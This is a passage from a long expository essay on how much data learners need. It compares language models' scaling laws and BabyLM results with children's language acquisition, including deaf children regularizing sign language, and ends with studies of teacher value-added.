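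Patel and Han's result therefore supports one half of the strong claim and counts against the other. At small scale, and once everyone uses transformers, a model's score depends more on its training text than on its training recipe. But the text improved because people found ways to extract it cleanly from web pages, remove duplicates and predict which pages would help, and they tested these ideas by training models on the results. Improving text this way is a builder's skill, just as designing an optimizer is, and so was Banko and Brill's choice of passages to label.

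It is unclear from the experiment how much of the 12-fold gain comes from better text selection, because the newer collections also had different pages to select from. Applying UltraFineWeb's classifier to a 2019 web crawl would separate the two effects. If most of the gain remained, the web in 2019 already contained the text needed to train a much better model than GPT-2, but GPT-2's builders didn't know how to select it.

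## How much language a child and a language model each need

Even the small models in Patel and Han's grid were each trained on up to several billion tokens. People learn to speak, read and reason from far less, so comparing them with models is a way to test whether the quantity of data determines capability. Patel's essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026) compares the two in tokens. A person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in roughly 200 million tokens between birth and adulthood. A frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, trains on tens to hundreds of trillions, which is between 50,000 and a million times as much. By this count, people have much higher *sample efficiency* than language models, meaning that they need less data to reach a given skill.

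The figure of 2,000 words an hour for people is, if anything, too high. Over a 16-hour day, it comes to nearly 12 million words a year. In *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) use a lower estimate of 2 to 7 million words a year, including overheard speech, or 24 to 84 million by the age of 12. They also note that how much speech is addressed to a child varies by a factor of ten or more across cultures and social groups.

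If the volume of data alone determined capability, adults would be far weaker than the models. By the Chinchilla formula, an infinitely large model trained on 200 million tokens would have a loss of about 3.6 or 3.7, equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among nearly 40 equally likely tokens. Chinchilla's own loss is equivalent to choosing among about seven. The estimate for 200 million tokens extrapolates well below the 5 billion tokens of the formula's smallest runs, but no plausible correction would make such a model as capable as an educated adult.

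People also need less data than models to learn physical skills. Patel points out that people learn to steer an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while robots trained on millions of hours of recorded demonstrations still can't do complex, open-ended work. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Patel estimates that even counting the teenager's 16 years of seeing and moving, this is a thousandth or less of the experience Waymo and Tesla have needed for their self-driving cars.

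### Whether a larger model could close the gap

Larger models need less data to reach a given loss. The brain has at least 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, while Patel estimates that current frontier models have roughly 5 trillion parameters. If a synapse is roughly equivalent to a parameter, models may only have to grow another ten- or hundredfold to learn as efficiently as people.

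Patel answers with the Chinchilla formula, in which the loss is E + A/N^α + B/D^β for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens. Training compute is proportional to N times D. Suppose a developer makes the model 1% larger and cuts the data by 1%, which leaves the compute unchanged. The parameter term A/N^α falls by α percent of itself, and the data term B/D^β rises by β percent of itself. At the best division of compute these two changes cancel:

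α × (parameter term) = β × (data term)

With the original exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the parameter term is 0.28/0.34, or about 0.82, of the data term. Now let the number of parameters go to infinity. The parameter term vanishes, and the data term can grow to 1.82 times its old size before the loss is back where it started. Since the data term is proportional to 1/D^β, the developer can reduce the data by a factor of

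1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

Patel rounds this to ten. So a model of unlimited size would still need thousands of times as much text as a person, and Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve.

Patel adds that other constants would not change the nature of the result, but this is true only within limits. The general expression for the saving is (1 + β/α)^(1/β), which is about 7 with the corrected constants of Besiroglu and colleagues but grows quickly as the exponents shrink. Gundlach and colleagues found that a transformer's loss approaches its floor with an exponent of 0.093 in compute. If α and β are equal, this corresponds to about 0.19 for each and a saving of about 40-fold. Equal exponents would have to be about 0.06 to explain even a 50,000-fold gap, far below any of these fits.

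The starting point matters more, because the calculation assumes a model with the best balance of size and data. Developers often train a smaller model on much more text, since small models cost less to run. For a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the corrected formula gives a parameter term five or six times the data term, and an infinitely large model could match its performance with 150 to 200 times less text. That would still be 80 billion tokens or more, at least 400 times what a person takes in.

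The calculation also assumes that the two terms simply add, which is harder to check. The formula has no term through which a bigger model learns more from each token, and the training runs behind it stopped at about 16 billion parameters, over 6,000 times fewer than the brain has synapses. It describes models trained on most of their text only once, although a few repeated passes work nearly as well as new text. The formula predicts loss, and by 2022 language models were already better than people at predicting the next token. People's skill with language evidently doesn't depend on reaching a low loss, so it isn't quite right to say that they reach the same loss with less data. The calculation is good evidence that enlarging present transformers will not make them learn from as little data as people do, but it cannot show how much a brain-sized learner of another design would need.

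### What people bring to a new task

A person starting a new task already knows a great deal, while a network with random starting weights knows nothing. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much this prior knowledge helps. They built a browser game in which a figure climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, picks up a key and reaches a door. They then redrew the game to hide one kind of familiar cue at a time, but kept the layout, reward and shortest route the same. For each version, they recruited 120 new players online and told them nothing about the goal.

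| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Background textured like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| The same background, and every platform and ladder different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
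| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues about objects hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When the key and door were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. With all the object cues hidden, players moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorizing the game. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25.

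The researchers also tested a program that learns by trial and reward, using a smaller game because the full one was too hard for it. Forty people finished the small game with about 3,000 key presses, and another forty needed about 6,500 in a version where new textures removed the familiar cues. The program took about 4 million in both versions. It needed a bonus for curiosity to do so, since a standard method without one was still far from finishing after 10 million steps.

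By these numbers, the program needed about 1,300 times as many actions as people in the familiar version and about 600 times as many in the unfamiliar one. Even if people slowed down elevenfold, as they did in the hardest version of the large game, the ratio would still be around 120. The visual cues therefore account for perhaps a factor of ten, out of more than a thousand. But the players still knew, among other things, that objects fall, that the left key moves the figure left and that a game has a goal. When Dubey and colleagues also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, the researchers could hardly finish the game themselves, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times. The experiment therefore gives a lower limit on the value of prior knowledge, and nobody knows how much of the remaining factor would disappear if players lost all of that knowledge.

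Prior knowledge can also make the final result worse. In another small game, the researchers drew a robot and a princess and hid rewards in the empty space around them. Thirty players went straight to the princess, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Evolution and the senses

Some of this knowledge seems to be present very early. Infants expect an object to move as a connected whole at two months, but they don't learn to quickly recognize individual objects until 18 to 24 months. Dubey and colleagues observed that the earlier a kind of knowledge appears in infancy, the more removing it slowed their adult players. Linguists have long debated a similar idea about grammar. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) recounts Noam Chomsky's argument that the sentences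 a child hears fit infinitely many grammars, so children must be born with constraints that lead them to the right one.

On this view, evolution was our pretraining, so it is unfair to count only the words a person hears in one lifetime. Patel replies that the genome is too small for this. It has about 3 billion letters, which at two bits each is 750 megabytes, and only 1–2% of it codes for proteins. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes. The genome therefore cannot hold anything like the connections of a trained brain, which have to form during life. Patel thinks evolution found something closer to good hyperparameters and loss functions, the measures of error or success that guide learning.

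The genome is too small to specify a brain's weights, but it could specify strong assumptions, which can be very short. In a small-scale example, Dubey and colleagues' program needed no more steps when the meaning of objects was hidden, but nearly twice as many when similar things no longer looked alike. The researchers attribute this to its convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors everywhere in an image. A few lines of code had given the program a useful assumption without any training data. Innate rewards could be similarly compact. Agent57, a game-playing program with built-in rewards for novelty, beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 Atari games in a common test set, including some in which the score gives almost no guidance. If evolution supplied assumptions and rewards like these, they belong with the algorithm rather than the data, although finding them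 took hundreds of millions of years of trials.

Patel also replies that evolution cannot explain why an already pretrained model still needs so much data for each further skill. Developers hire hundreds of experts to write examples and grading guides for a single kind of office work, and the model then makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task. An educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred professors. This argument is only partly right, because a frontier model that reads the documentation of an unfamiliar programming tool can often use it at once, much as an experienced programmer would. But the model learns this *in context*, from text in its input, without any change to its weights, and it loses the knowledge when the text is removed. Patel's examples concern skills that developers want to make permanent.

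The comparison also leaves out the senses. A child hears the word "dog" while looking at one, and already knows much about objects and animals before learning the word. A model trained only on text has to work out the meaning from the words that occur around it. How much data the senses add depends on how it is counted. Patel puts this at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, which is less than the text used to train a frontier model. A calculation from the nerve fibres of the eye gives a much higher figure. Each eye has about a million fibres, each carrying about 10 bits a second. With a small allowance for the second eye, which sees mostly the same scene, this comes to about 2.4 × 10^15 bits over the 200 million seconds that a child is awake before the age of 12. A collection of 40 trillion tokens contains about 1.6 × 10^14 bits, if a token carries 4 bits. By this count the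 child has received 15 times as much information as the model, although much of it comes from seeing the same room again and again.

Patel and Steven Byrnes point to people who lack these senses. Byrnes estimates that more than 99% of sensory data is visual, yet people born blind are as intelligent as anyone else, and Byrnes says the same of deafblind people. Patel adds that deaf people take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language, but this is doubtful, because signed conversation is language too. The argument from blindness is much stronger. It shows that the volume of sensory data cannot explain human intelligence, but it leaves open whether people need some sensory experience, since a blind child still touches things, moves about and talks to people who respond.

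### The case that most of the gap is an artefact

Some people argue that the gap between how much language a child and a model need mostly disappears when examined closely, partly because the largest ratios compare an experienced person with an untrained network. They say the rest of the gap has familiar causes that developers know roughly how to remove.

One of these causes is planning. People can imagine the results of an action before they take it, so they learn more from each real experience. Some programs similarly learn a model of their environment and then practise inside it. Dreamer 4 learned to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft, a task that takes thousands of steps, from 2,500 hours of recorded play and without playing the game itself. It did much better than earlier programs that had imitated 100 times as much recorded play. EfficientZero V2 gets about two hours of play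 on each Atari game, and its median score over 26 games is 1.29 times the human level. Its results are very uneven, though. It beats people on 15 of the games, but on Private Eye, where rewards are rare and exploration matters, it scores 100 points, compared with about 70,000 for a person. Language models have no comparable training. They practise by making real attempts at tasks that are easy to check automatically.

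Economics is another cause. While fresh text was plentiful, developers had little reason to extract everything from each page, though methods for doing so exist. Size also matters, particularly in cars. The network that steers a Tesla has to fit into 16 gigabytes of memory, which holds at most about 32 billion parameters, several thousand times fewer than a brain's synapses. By the logic of the Chinchilla formula, a network that small needs an enormous number of miles of driving data to make up for its size.

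Nearly all of these remedies reduce the data a model needs by using more compute. Imagined practice, repeated reading and larger networks all require more computation per real example. People who hold this view therefore expect models to become more sample-efficient without any great discovery, but they still expect human-level learning to take a lot of compute.

Byrnes agrees that it is unfair to compare 30 hours of driving lessons with a fleet's entire mileage, because the teenager has a lifetime of other experience. Byrnes proposes a fairer comparison, in which any existing general learning algorithm gets the equivalent of 18 years of exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then 30 hours in a real car. If the result could drive like a person, Byrnes argues, somebody would have done it already, since it would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have been doing.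 One defender of the opposite view replied that a greatly enlarged EfficientZero V2 might learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, and put the chance at about 60%. The defender also granted that a few algorithmic ideas are still missing.

Byrnes also counts imagined practice as part of how a system learns. If a program learns the rules of a game from 100 real games and then simulates 40 million, the simulated games are still an important fact about its learning. People who are replaying a memory are not paying attention to anything else, so their rehearsal replaces new experience instead of adding to it. Byrnes considers the idea that the brain is a gigantic language model coherent but wrong, partly because brains keep learning throughout life and because the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a transformer.

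Both sides agree that something is missing from the design of present language models. They disagree about whether researchers already know the missing parts and how much compute those parts will need to run. Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics card could be enough to train a system with human-level intelligence, but bases this mainly on estimates of how much computation the brain does. The sample-efficiency gap can't settle how much compute is needed, because a learner that needs little data may still need a lot of compute.

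### Models trained on a child's allowance of words

Since 2023 an annual competition called BabyLM has tested how much a better design can achieve with little text. Its organizers were struck that Chinchilla, by now an old model, was trained on well over 10,000 words for every word a 13-year-old has heard. In the main track, Strict, entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words. In Strict-Small the limit is 10 million, about what a child hears in the first two to five years. In the first round, just over half of the text the organizers supplied was transcribed or scripted speech, and the rest included children's books and simple encyclopedia articles.

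The winners of that round built on LTG-BERT, a transformer variant that combines several recent refinements. It learns by filling in hidden words, using the text on both sides of the gap. Warstadt and colleagues report that these entries scored higher on the competition's tests than models trained on trillions of words, including Llama 2. The tests somewhat favour small, specialised models, since they consist of choosing the more grammatical of two sentences and of tasks for which the model gets additional training. Many entrants tried to imitate how children learn by ordering the text from simple to complex, but this mostly did not help.

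The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, learns both by filling in hidden words and by predicting the next word. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes the results of the third round, in which the organizers used GPT-BERT as a baseline. They had noticed that more passes through the text gave better scores, so they limited entrants in this round to the equivalent of ten passes. The scores below are averages over the language tasks.

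| Model, third round | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design, plain next-word training | 49.1 | 55.4 |
| GPT-BERT, best of six scores | 57.3 | 63.0 |
| Winning entry on language tasks | 58.3 | 58.4 |

GPT-BERT scored higher with 10 million words than the GPT-2 design did with 100 million. The comparison slightly favors GPT-BERT because it uses the best of several versions, but four of the six scores at 10 million words exceed the GPT-2 design's 55.4. Changing the design and training task therefore helped more than using ten times as much text. Both models are conventional, and they are more like each other than either is like a brain. The winning entries also changed the training procedure. The one trained on 10 million words hid difficult words more often than easy ones. The one trained on 100 million learned by diffusion, restoring text from which many words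 were missing, but it did not beat GPT-BERT. In both tracks, Charpentier and colleagues found no strong relation between the compute an entrant used and its score.

How close these models come to people depends on the test. On BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs that differ in one point of grammar, some models in the 100-million-word track did about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, all of them did worse than both that model and people. They also could not reliably learn in context. The organizers cite earlier work in which the mechanism behind this ability formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. So the quick learning that makes frontier models look sample-efficient comes from training on far more language than a child ever hears.

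Neither training on images nor feedback from a larger model has closed the gap. In the 2025 round, entrants could have a larger model correct or grade what their own model wrote, and could also train on captioned images. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) report in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* that no entry with a teacher outperformed the best text-only models and no entry with images beat the organizers' baselines. Captioned photographs are a poor substitute for a child's surroundings, and entrants had to use image features computed in advance by another program, so the image results are weak evidence about how much the senses help in learning language. The fourth round, in 2026, permits both methods in the main tracks instead of giving them separate tracks, and adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

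On 8 September 2026 the top two entries on the public leaderboard for 10 million words came from Qiushi Engine, an AI system that carries out research by itself. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system added compact restatements of the text, and later hid more of the nearby clues so that the model had to use information from further back. Its better entry scored 42.25 overall, and the best entry from anyone else scored 41.80. The overall score also counts how closely a model resembles humans in reading and word learning. After three years of competition, the leading models have learned a good deal of grammar from 10 million words, scoring 67 to 73% on BLiMP, a test of grammar. They have learned almost nothing about how objects behave, scoring 36 to 41% on questions about everyday physical actions, where guessing gives 37.5%.

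Bazin and colleagues doubt that even the grammar results reveal much about children. A model that makes ten passes through 100 million words gets a billion words of practice, while a child hears each sentence once. The organizers reply that people also revisit what they remember, but Bazin and colleagues see no justification for equating this with repeated training. The training text is also not always childlike. The second round's winner trained on equal parts of the official text, educational web pages and Cosmopedia, a collection of textbook-style passages written by a language model. Only about 10% of the total was speech addressed to children. Even with these advantages, the models that Bazin and colleagues reviewed generally stayed below human level on tests of syntax. Training on realistic child-directed text had mixed effects, which suggests that the special quality of what children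 hear is not the main thing the models lack.

### What the learner's design explains

These results strongly suggest that a learner's capability depends on more than its data. Children who hear ten times as much speech do not grasp the language ten times as well, and two modest variants of the transformer differ by more than a factor of ten in the text they need. Much of what lets people learn from so little must lie in the learner, whether it came from evolution or earlier experience. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), which describes an entry in the latest round, treats the 10-million-word track as the most revealing about a design's built-in assumptions because they matter most when data is scarcest.

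It is much less clear which part of the design is responsible. Nobody has given a model everything that a child gets, including a body, people who answer, and years of choosing what to look at next. Until someone does, we can't tell whether the child's advantage comes from a better learning rule or from richer experience. The BabyLM models are trained on about as many words as a child encounters, but they lack nearly everything else a child gets.

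Poor sample efficiency does not by itself limit how capable a model can become, either. Patel imagines a person who has to read every public program on GitHub before becoming a competent developer. Training such a person would make no sense, because they could work on only one project at a time, but training such a model does, because the developer pays for the training once and can spread the cost over billions of uses. For common tasks, then, slow learning is merely expensive. It limits capability where there are too few examples, as in jobs that bring new and unusual problems every day. A learner that needs a thousand examples will fail there at things a person picks up from two, no matter how much its developer spends on compute.

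## A deaf child who signed more consistently than his parents

Most children learn their language from many fluent speakers, so it is hard to tell how well they could learn from a poor teacher, but deaf children often have one. Only 5–10% of deaf signers are native users of a sign language, according to figures cited in *Statistical language learning* (Newport, 2016). Many deaf parents learned American Sign Language (ASL) as teenagers or adults, and people who start that late usually keep making grammatical errors.

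Singleton and Newport (2004), in *When learners surpass their models*, studied one child in this position, a deaf boy they called Simon. His only source of ASL was his parents, who were both deaf and had learned it after the age of 15. Bernath (2007) recounts in *Examining Impoverished Input* that his school did not use ASL and none of his classmates had deaf parents. When Simon was seven, Singleton and Newport tested him on ASL verbs of motion and compared him with his parents and with eight children of native signers.

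A single ASL verb of motion can express what takes a whole clause in English. The shape of the signer's hand shows what kind of thing is moving, such as a vehicle, and the hand's movement shows the path and manner of motion. The other hand can stand for a second object, and that hand's position shows where the object is. Each of these parts is a morpheme, the smallest unit of meaning, and has its own correct form. The test covered seven types of morpheme in three groups: motion, location and handshape.

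According to Newport's later summary, Simon's parents produced the correct form about 70–75% of the time, and Simon almost 90%. He did as well as the children of native signers on most morphemes, but not on handshape. Mandelshtam and Komarova's *When learners surpass their models* (2014), which shares its title with the original study, gives some of the scores for separate morphemes.

| What the signer produced | Each parent | Simon |
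|---|---|---|
| Correct motion and location | about 65–75% | about 20 points higher |
| Correct handshape for the second object | 43% and 37% | 59% |
| Correct sign for a plane | 44% and 11% | 67% |
| One particular wrong sign for a vehicle | 67% and 47% | 73% |

The last row is the most informative. Both parents often used the same wrong handshape for a vehicle, and Simon used it more regularly than either of them, so he had become more consistent without becoming more correct. Singleton and Newport also point out that the handshape system is complicated and children of native signers master it late, so at seven Simon may simply have been behind. Some handshapes combine several morphemes, such as one for size and one for shape, so a child who gets each of three parts right 85% of the time gets the whole sign right only 61% of the time.

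### Turning a majority into a rule

Where the parents usually signed correctly, their errors were inconsistent. Simon kept the form they used most and dropped nearly everything else, which turned their usual form into something close to a rule. Newport calls this *regularization*. A language model that minimizes its loss instead matches its teacher's frequencies. Simon behaved more like a model that always gives its most likely answer. Answering this way is also how a chess model came to outplay the people whose games it had copied.

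One boy's case cannot show whether other children do this, or whether an adult would have done the same. Studies of deaf children whose hearing parents sign even less consistently had the same outcome. *Regularizing Unpredictable Variation* (Hudson Kam and Newport, 2005) compared children with adults using small invented languages, in which the researchers could control every sentence. A determiner, a short word comparable to "the", sometimes followed a noun, and nothing in the sentence predicted whether it would appear. Forty adults learned one such language over six sessions by watching filmed scenes and hearing sentences about them. Depending on their group, they heard the determiner after 45%, 60%, 75% or all of the nouns. When they described new scenes, most used it about as often as they had heard it.

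Hudson Kam and Newport then taught a simpler language to children of about six and to a few more adults. Seven of the children heard the determiner after 60% of the nouns, and five of them followed a consistent rule. Of the adults who heard the same proportion, only two of eight were consistent in the first experiment and two of four in the second. Four of the five consistent children never used the determiner, even though most nouns in the sentences they heard had one. But the researchers had first taught the nouns on their own, without determiners, and if those lessons count, only 35% of the nouns had one, so leaving it out was the majority pattern. Some of the children may also have found the determiner hard to learn, since two of the eight who heard it after every noun in a sentence left it out too.

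A cleaner version of the experiment removed this ambiguity. In *Learning a Language from Inconsistent Input*, Austin, Schuler and colleagues (2021) followed every noun with one of two determiners, again unpredictably, using one 67% of the time and the other 33%. Adults used the more common one 67% of the time. Children aged five and six used it 86% of the time, and by the last day 11 of the 15 used it every time or all but once. In another version of the language, the proportions were the same but each noun always took the same determiner. The children learned this pattern and used the rarer determiner with the right nouns about 81% of the time, so they can evidently learn a rare form if they can tell when to use it.

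Adults and children here received the same sentences from the same teachers, but the children spoke a more regular language. That difference has to come from the learners, which is direct evidence against the view that the dataset determines the result. The adults were more accurate learners by the standard used to train language models. If we treat each group's frequencies as predictions, the adults' average loss is 0.63 and the children's is 0.75.

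Children and adults differ in degree, though. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* (Smith, Perfors and colleagues, 2017) reviews experiments in which adults regularized too, for instance when many forms competed or when they believed that the variation came from a speaker's mistakes. Children regularized less when the task was easier. A common explanation for the difference is that children have poorer memories and so lose the rarer forms, but Smith and colleagues doubt that this is the main cause, because limits on memory do not reliably make learners regularize more.

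### A learner with no preference for any grammar

Mandelshtam and Komarova showed that a very simple learner can do what Simon did. When a rule has two competing forms, the learner uses the first with probability i/L, where L is a fixed whole number and i is a counter that runs from 0 to L. The counter goes up by one each time the learner encounters the first form and down by one each time it encounters the other, but it never goes above L or below 0.

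Suppose the teacher uses the first form with probability ν. After a long time, moves from i up to i + 1 must be as common as moves back down, so

(chance of being at i) × ν = (chance of being at i + 1) × (1 − ν)

Each value of the counter is therefore λ = ν/(1 − ν) times as likely as the one below it. If the teacher uses the first form 70% of the time, λ is 2.33, and the learner spends most of its time near the top of the range. Averaging i/L over all the values gives the share of the time that the learner uses the first form:

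P = 1 + (1/L) × [(L + 1)/(λ^(L+1) − 1) − 1/(λ − 1)]

Mandelshtam and Komarova prove that when ν is above one half, P is larger than ν and approaches 1 as L grows. With L = 1, the learner repeats the last form it encountered, so it matches the teacher's 70%. With L = 9, it uses the more frequent form 92% of the time, and with L = 100, 99%. A large L makes each step small, which limits the effect of an occasional error by the teacher but also slows learning. The learner also takes longer to settle when the teacher is less consistent, which fits the suggestion that Simon was still catching up on handshapes.

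The same arithmetic makes a correct form rarer when it is in the minority. With L = 9, a form that the teacher uses 40% of the time falls to 20%. Simon's parents used the wrong vehicle sign 57% of the time on average. With L = 9 this becomes 73%, which matches Simon's own figure. That value of L was chosen to fit, but it also turns 70% into 92%, not far above his overall score. Mandelshtam and Komarova say only that their fits are roughly right, because the published scores average over several morphemes.

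When a sign has more than two forms, a learner can adopt the most common one even if it is used less than half the time. This might explain how Simon learned the plane sign, which his parents got right only 28% of the time on average. The correct sign could have been the most common only if they used at least three different wrong ones. The average also assumes that Simon saw both parents sign equally often, but he may have learned more from the parent who got it right 44% of the time.

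Nothing in this learner favours one grammar over another, so Mandelshtam and Komarova conclude that a child can surpass its source without any innate sense of grammar. That goes a little too far, because the model's designers specify in advance which signs are rival forms of one rule and treat every rule separately. A child has to work out both from a stream of signing.

### What regularization leaves unexplained

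Bernath uses a different test of Simon to argue for innate structure. An ASL verb can change its movement to show number (giving to each of several people) or aspect (how an action unfolds over time), and fluent signers can make both changes to one verb. Simon's parents made single changes reasonably well. When a verb needed both, Simon was right every time, while his mother was right 25% of the time and his father never was. Both parents preferred to express the combined meaning with extra signs.

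A learner that only strengthened the most common solution would have copied the extra signs. Bernath argues that only young children can turn what they see into formal grammatical features, because they have access to Universal Grammar, an inborn system that in Chomsky's theory underlies all languages. But Simon had seen plenty of verbs with one change or the other. If he learned each change as a separate rule, he could have combined them without ever seeing the combination done well. He would still need a tendency to treat the two changes as separate parts that combine freely. Mandelshtam and Komarova build that separation into their model, and Bernath takes it to be part of our biology. We cannot tell from Simon's scores where the tendency comes from or whether it is specific to language.

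Other experiments do show that learners prefer some patterns over others, regardless of which is most frequent in what they hear. Languages tend to put modifiers, such as adjectives and numerals, on the same side of the noun. Newport describes an experiment in which adults learned artificial languages with variable word order, some of which mostly broke this tendency. The adults shifted what they had heard slightly towards the same-side pattern, and children make such changes much more strongly. Newport thinks that one process of statistical learning, with biases that weaken with age, can explain both these changes and regularization, without innate knowledge of the universal patterns. Whether or not such knowledge is innate, the learner contributes something that the data does not contain.

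### A new sign language in Nicaragua

Deaf children in Nicaragua had even less sign language to learn from than Simon. Deaf Nicaraguans had little contact with each other before the 1970s. A school in Managua opened in 1977 with 25 deaf pupils, and by 1983 it and a vocational school had more than 400. The teachers tried to teach lip-reading and spoken Spanish, with little success. But the pupils gestured to each other on the buses and in the school grounds, and developed a rudimentary sign language. Each year's new pupils learned it from those already there.

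In *Children Creating Language*, Senghas and Coppola (2001) compared 13 signers who had joined this community by 1983 with 11 who had joined later. Each watched a two-minute cartoon and told the story to another deaf person. The researchers counted how often the signers made a sign towards a particular point in space instead of in front of the chest. Someone who signs "see" and then "pay" towards the same point can show that both happened to the same man. The earlier group linked signs in this way 0.63 times per verb and the later group 0.88 times. Both groups moved signs to one side for other purposes about equally often, so the later group had given an existing device a more definite grammatical function rather than just becoming livelier signers.

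The gain appeared only among people who had joined by the age of ten. If adult intelligence or long practice built a language, the earlier group should have been ahead, since its members had been signing for 14 years on average and the later group for eight. The sample was small, with eight signers in each age band. Bernath describes a later study by Senghas with a similar result. Older signers accepted certain verbs with or without a change of direction to show who was involved, while younger signers almost always required the change.

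Such changes can accumulate across learners even when each one is small. Smith and colleagues describe an experiment in which one adult learned an artificial language, the next learned from what the first produced, and so on. At the start, two plural markers alternated unpredictably, and most learners reproduced the variation fairly faithfully. After five learners, the most common outcome was a language in which each noun had its own fixed marker, a system that no learner's teacher had used.

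### What children still need from others

Regularization depends on input. Simon could not have learned ASL without the pattern in his parents' signing, where the correct form was usually the most common one. Deaf children who see no sign language invent their own gestures, known as homesign, and put them in a more regular order than their mothers do. But Senghas and Coppola know of no child who has produced a complete language alone.

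The input also has to come early. Berk (2003), in *Sensitive Period Effects on the Acquisition of Language*, followed two deaf children, Mei and Cal, who had no regular exposure to any language until they were about six and were then immersed in ASL. They rarely made mistakes with verbs that keep one form or that point to a place. But a little over half of the verbs they used change direction to show who does something to whom. They got these right only about 20% of the time, by Bernath's account, and did not improve over the months of observation. Although they had probably met better signers than Simon's parents, they did worse than children who had signed from birth.

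Children who start even later do worse. *American Sign Language Syntax and Analogical Reasoning Skills* reports the best results for children who learned ASL from their parents from birth, followed by those who first met it before the age of 6, those who first met it at school before 12, and those who first met it at school after 12. People who start later have also had fewer years of practice at any given age, so this ranking reflects both starting age and practice. Among Nicaraguan signers with at least four and a half years of exposure, though, those who had joined the signing community after the age of ten still used space only 0.7 times per verb, compared with 1.5 for those who had joined before six and a half.

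The teacher's skill matters as well, at least for vocabulary. Among 44 deaf children whose hearing parents were learning ASL, the better the parents understood ASL, the more signs their children produced. The link was absent at about 19 months and strong by about four years. Causation may partly run the other way, since parents of a child who signs a lot have more reason to improve. Even the most skilled parents were only at the level of students after three or four semesters, yet their children reliably had vocabularies normal for their age. Vocabulary follows the teacher more closely than grammar does, probably because a child can make an inconsistent rule consistent but cannot learn an established sign that nobody around them uses.

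## How much school teachers and hours of practice matter

Deaf children's vocabularies depend on how well their parents sign, but studies of this have covered only a few dozen families. Schools allow a much larger comparison, because thousands of teachers cover the same curriculum and their pupils sit the same tests. Some teachers get pupils who were already ahead, which would distort a comparison of average scores. Economists therefore estimate a teacher's *value-added*, which is how much better the teacher's pupils do than their earlier scores and other characteristics predict.

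Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I*, used more than 18 million maths and English scores from a large American school district, later identified as New York City. The scores came from over 2.5 million pupils in grades 3 to 8 between 1989 and 2009. The researchers predicted each pupil's score from the previous year's scores, the pupil's age, absences and other details, and the make-up of the class and school. They then averaged the difference between actual and predicted scores for each class.

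Some of that difference is luck, such as a dog barking on the day of the test. The researchers therefore forecast a teacher's effect in one year from the results of the teacher's classes in other years. In elementary-school maths, the correlation between results one year apart was 0.43. If a single earlier class had beaten its prediction by 0.2 standard deviations, the forecast would be only 0.43 × 0.2, or about 0.09 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures spread, and someone one standard deviation above the average on a bell curve is ahead of 84% of people.

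A teacher one standard deviation better than average raises scores by about 0.14 standard deviations in maths and 0.10 in English over a year. This moves a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 56th in maths and the 54th in English. That year's teacher accounts for about 2% of the variance in pupils' maths scores and 1% in English, which are the squares of 0.14 and 0.10.

These are the effects of a single year, and they only partly add up because they fade. Chetty and colleagues estimate that if teachers added an extra 0.1 standard deviations in every grade from kindergarten to eighth, pupils would finish 0.34 standard deviations higher, at about the 63rd percentile. Without fading, the nine gains would total 0.9.

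### Whether the effect is really the teacher's

Value-added would be biased if principals or parents steered stronger pupils to certain teachers in ways that the records don't show. To test for this, Chetty and colleagues looked at what happened when teachers changed schools or grades. Suppose a grade has three classes and a new teacher's value-added in maths is 0.3 higher than the departing teacher's. If value-added is accurate, the average maths score for the whole grade should rise by 0.1, however the school divides the pupils among the classes.

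Across all such changes, scores moved by 97.4% of the predicted amount. The 2.6% shortfall, called forecast bias, was not statistically different from zero and had an upper bound of 9.1%. When the researchers left out pupils' earlier scores, the bias exceeded 40%. In a comparison that ignores earlier scores, much of the apparent effect of good teaching may therefore come from pupils who were already ahead.

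Rothstein (2017), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, repeated the analysis in North Carolina and got nearly the same result, but argued that the test was flawed. When the teachers' average value-added rose by one point, the new pupils' scores from the year before were already 0.144 points higher, though the new teachers could not have affected those scores. Better teachers seemed to be arriving together with better-prepared pupils. After adjusting for this, Rothstein put the forecast bias at around 15%.

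In a reply with the same title, Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2017) argued that the earlier scores are not independent evidence. A teacher who moves from fourth to fifth grade may have taught the same children the year before, so the same test results can raise both the teacher's value-added and the pupils' earlier scores. In New York, the corresponding figure fell from 0.171 to 0.052 when they excluded teachers who had taught the same pupils the previous year, and the main result hardly changed. This overlap explains much of the pattern, but not why Rothstein also found a link with pupils' race and family poverty, which involve no test scores. The New York data, however, showed no similar link with parents' income.

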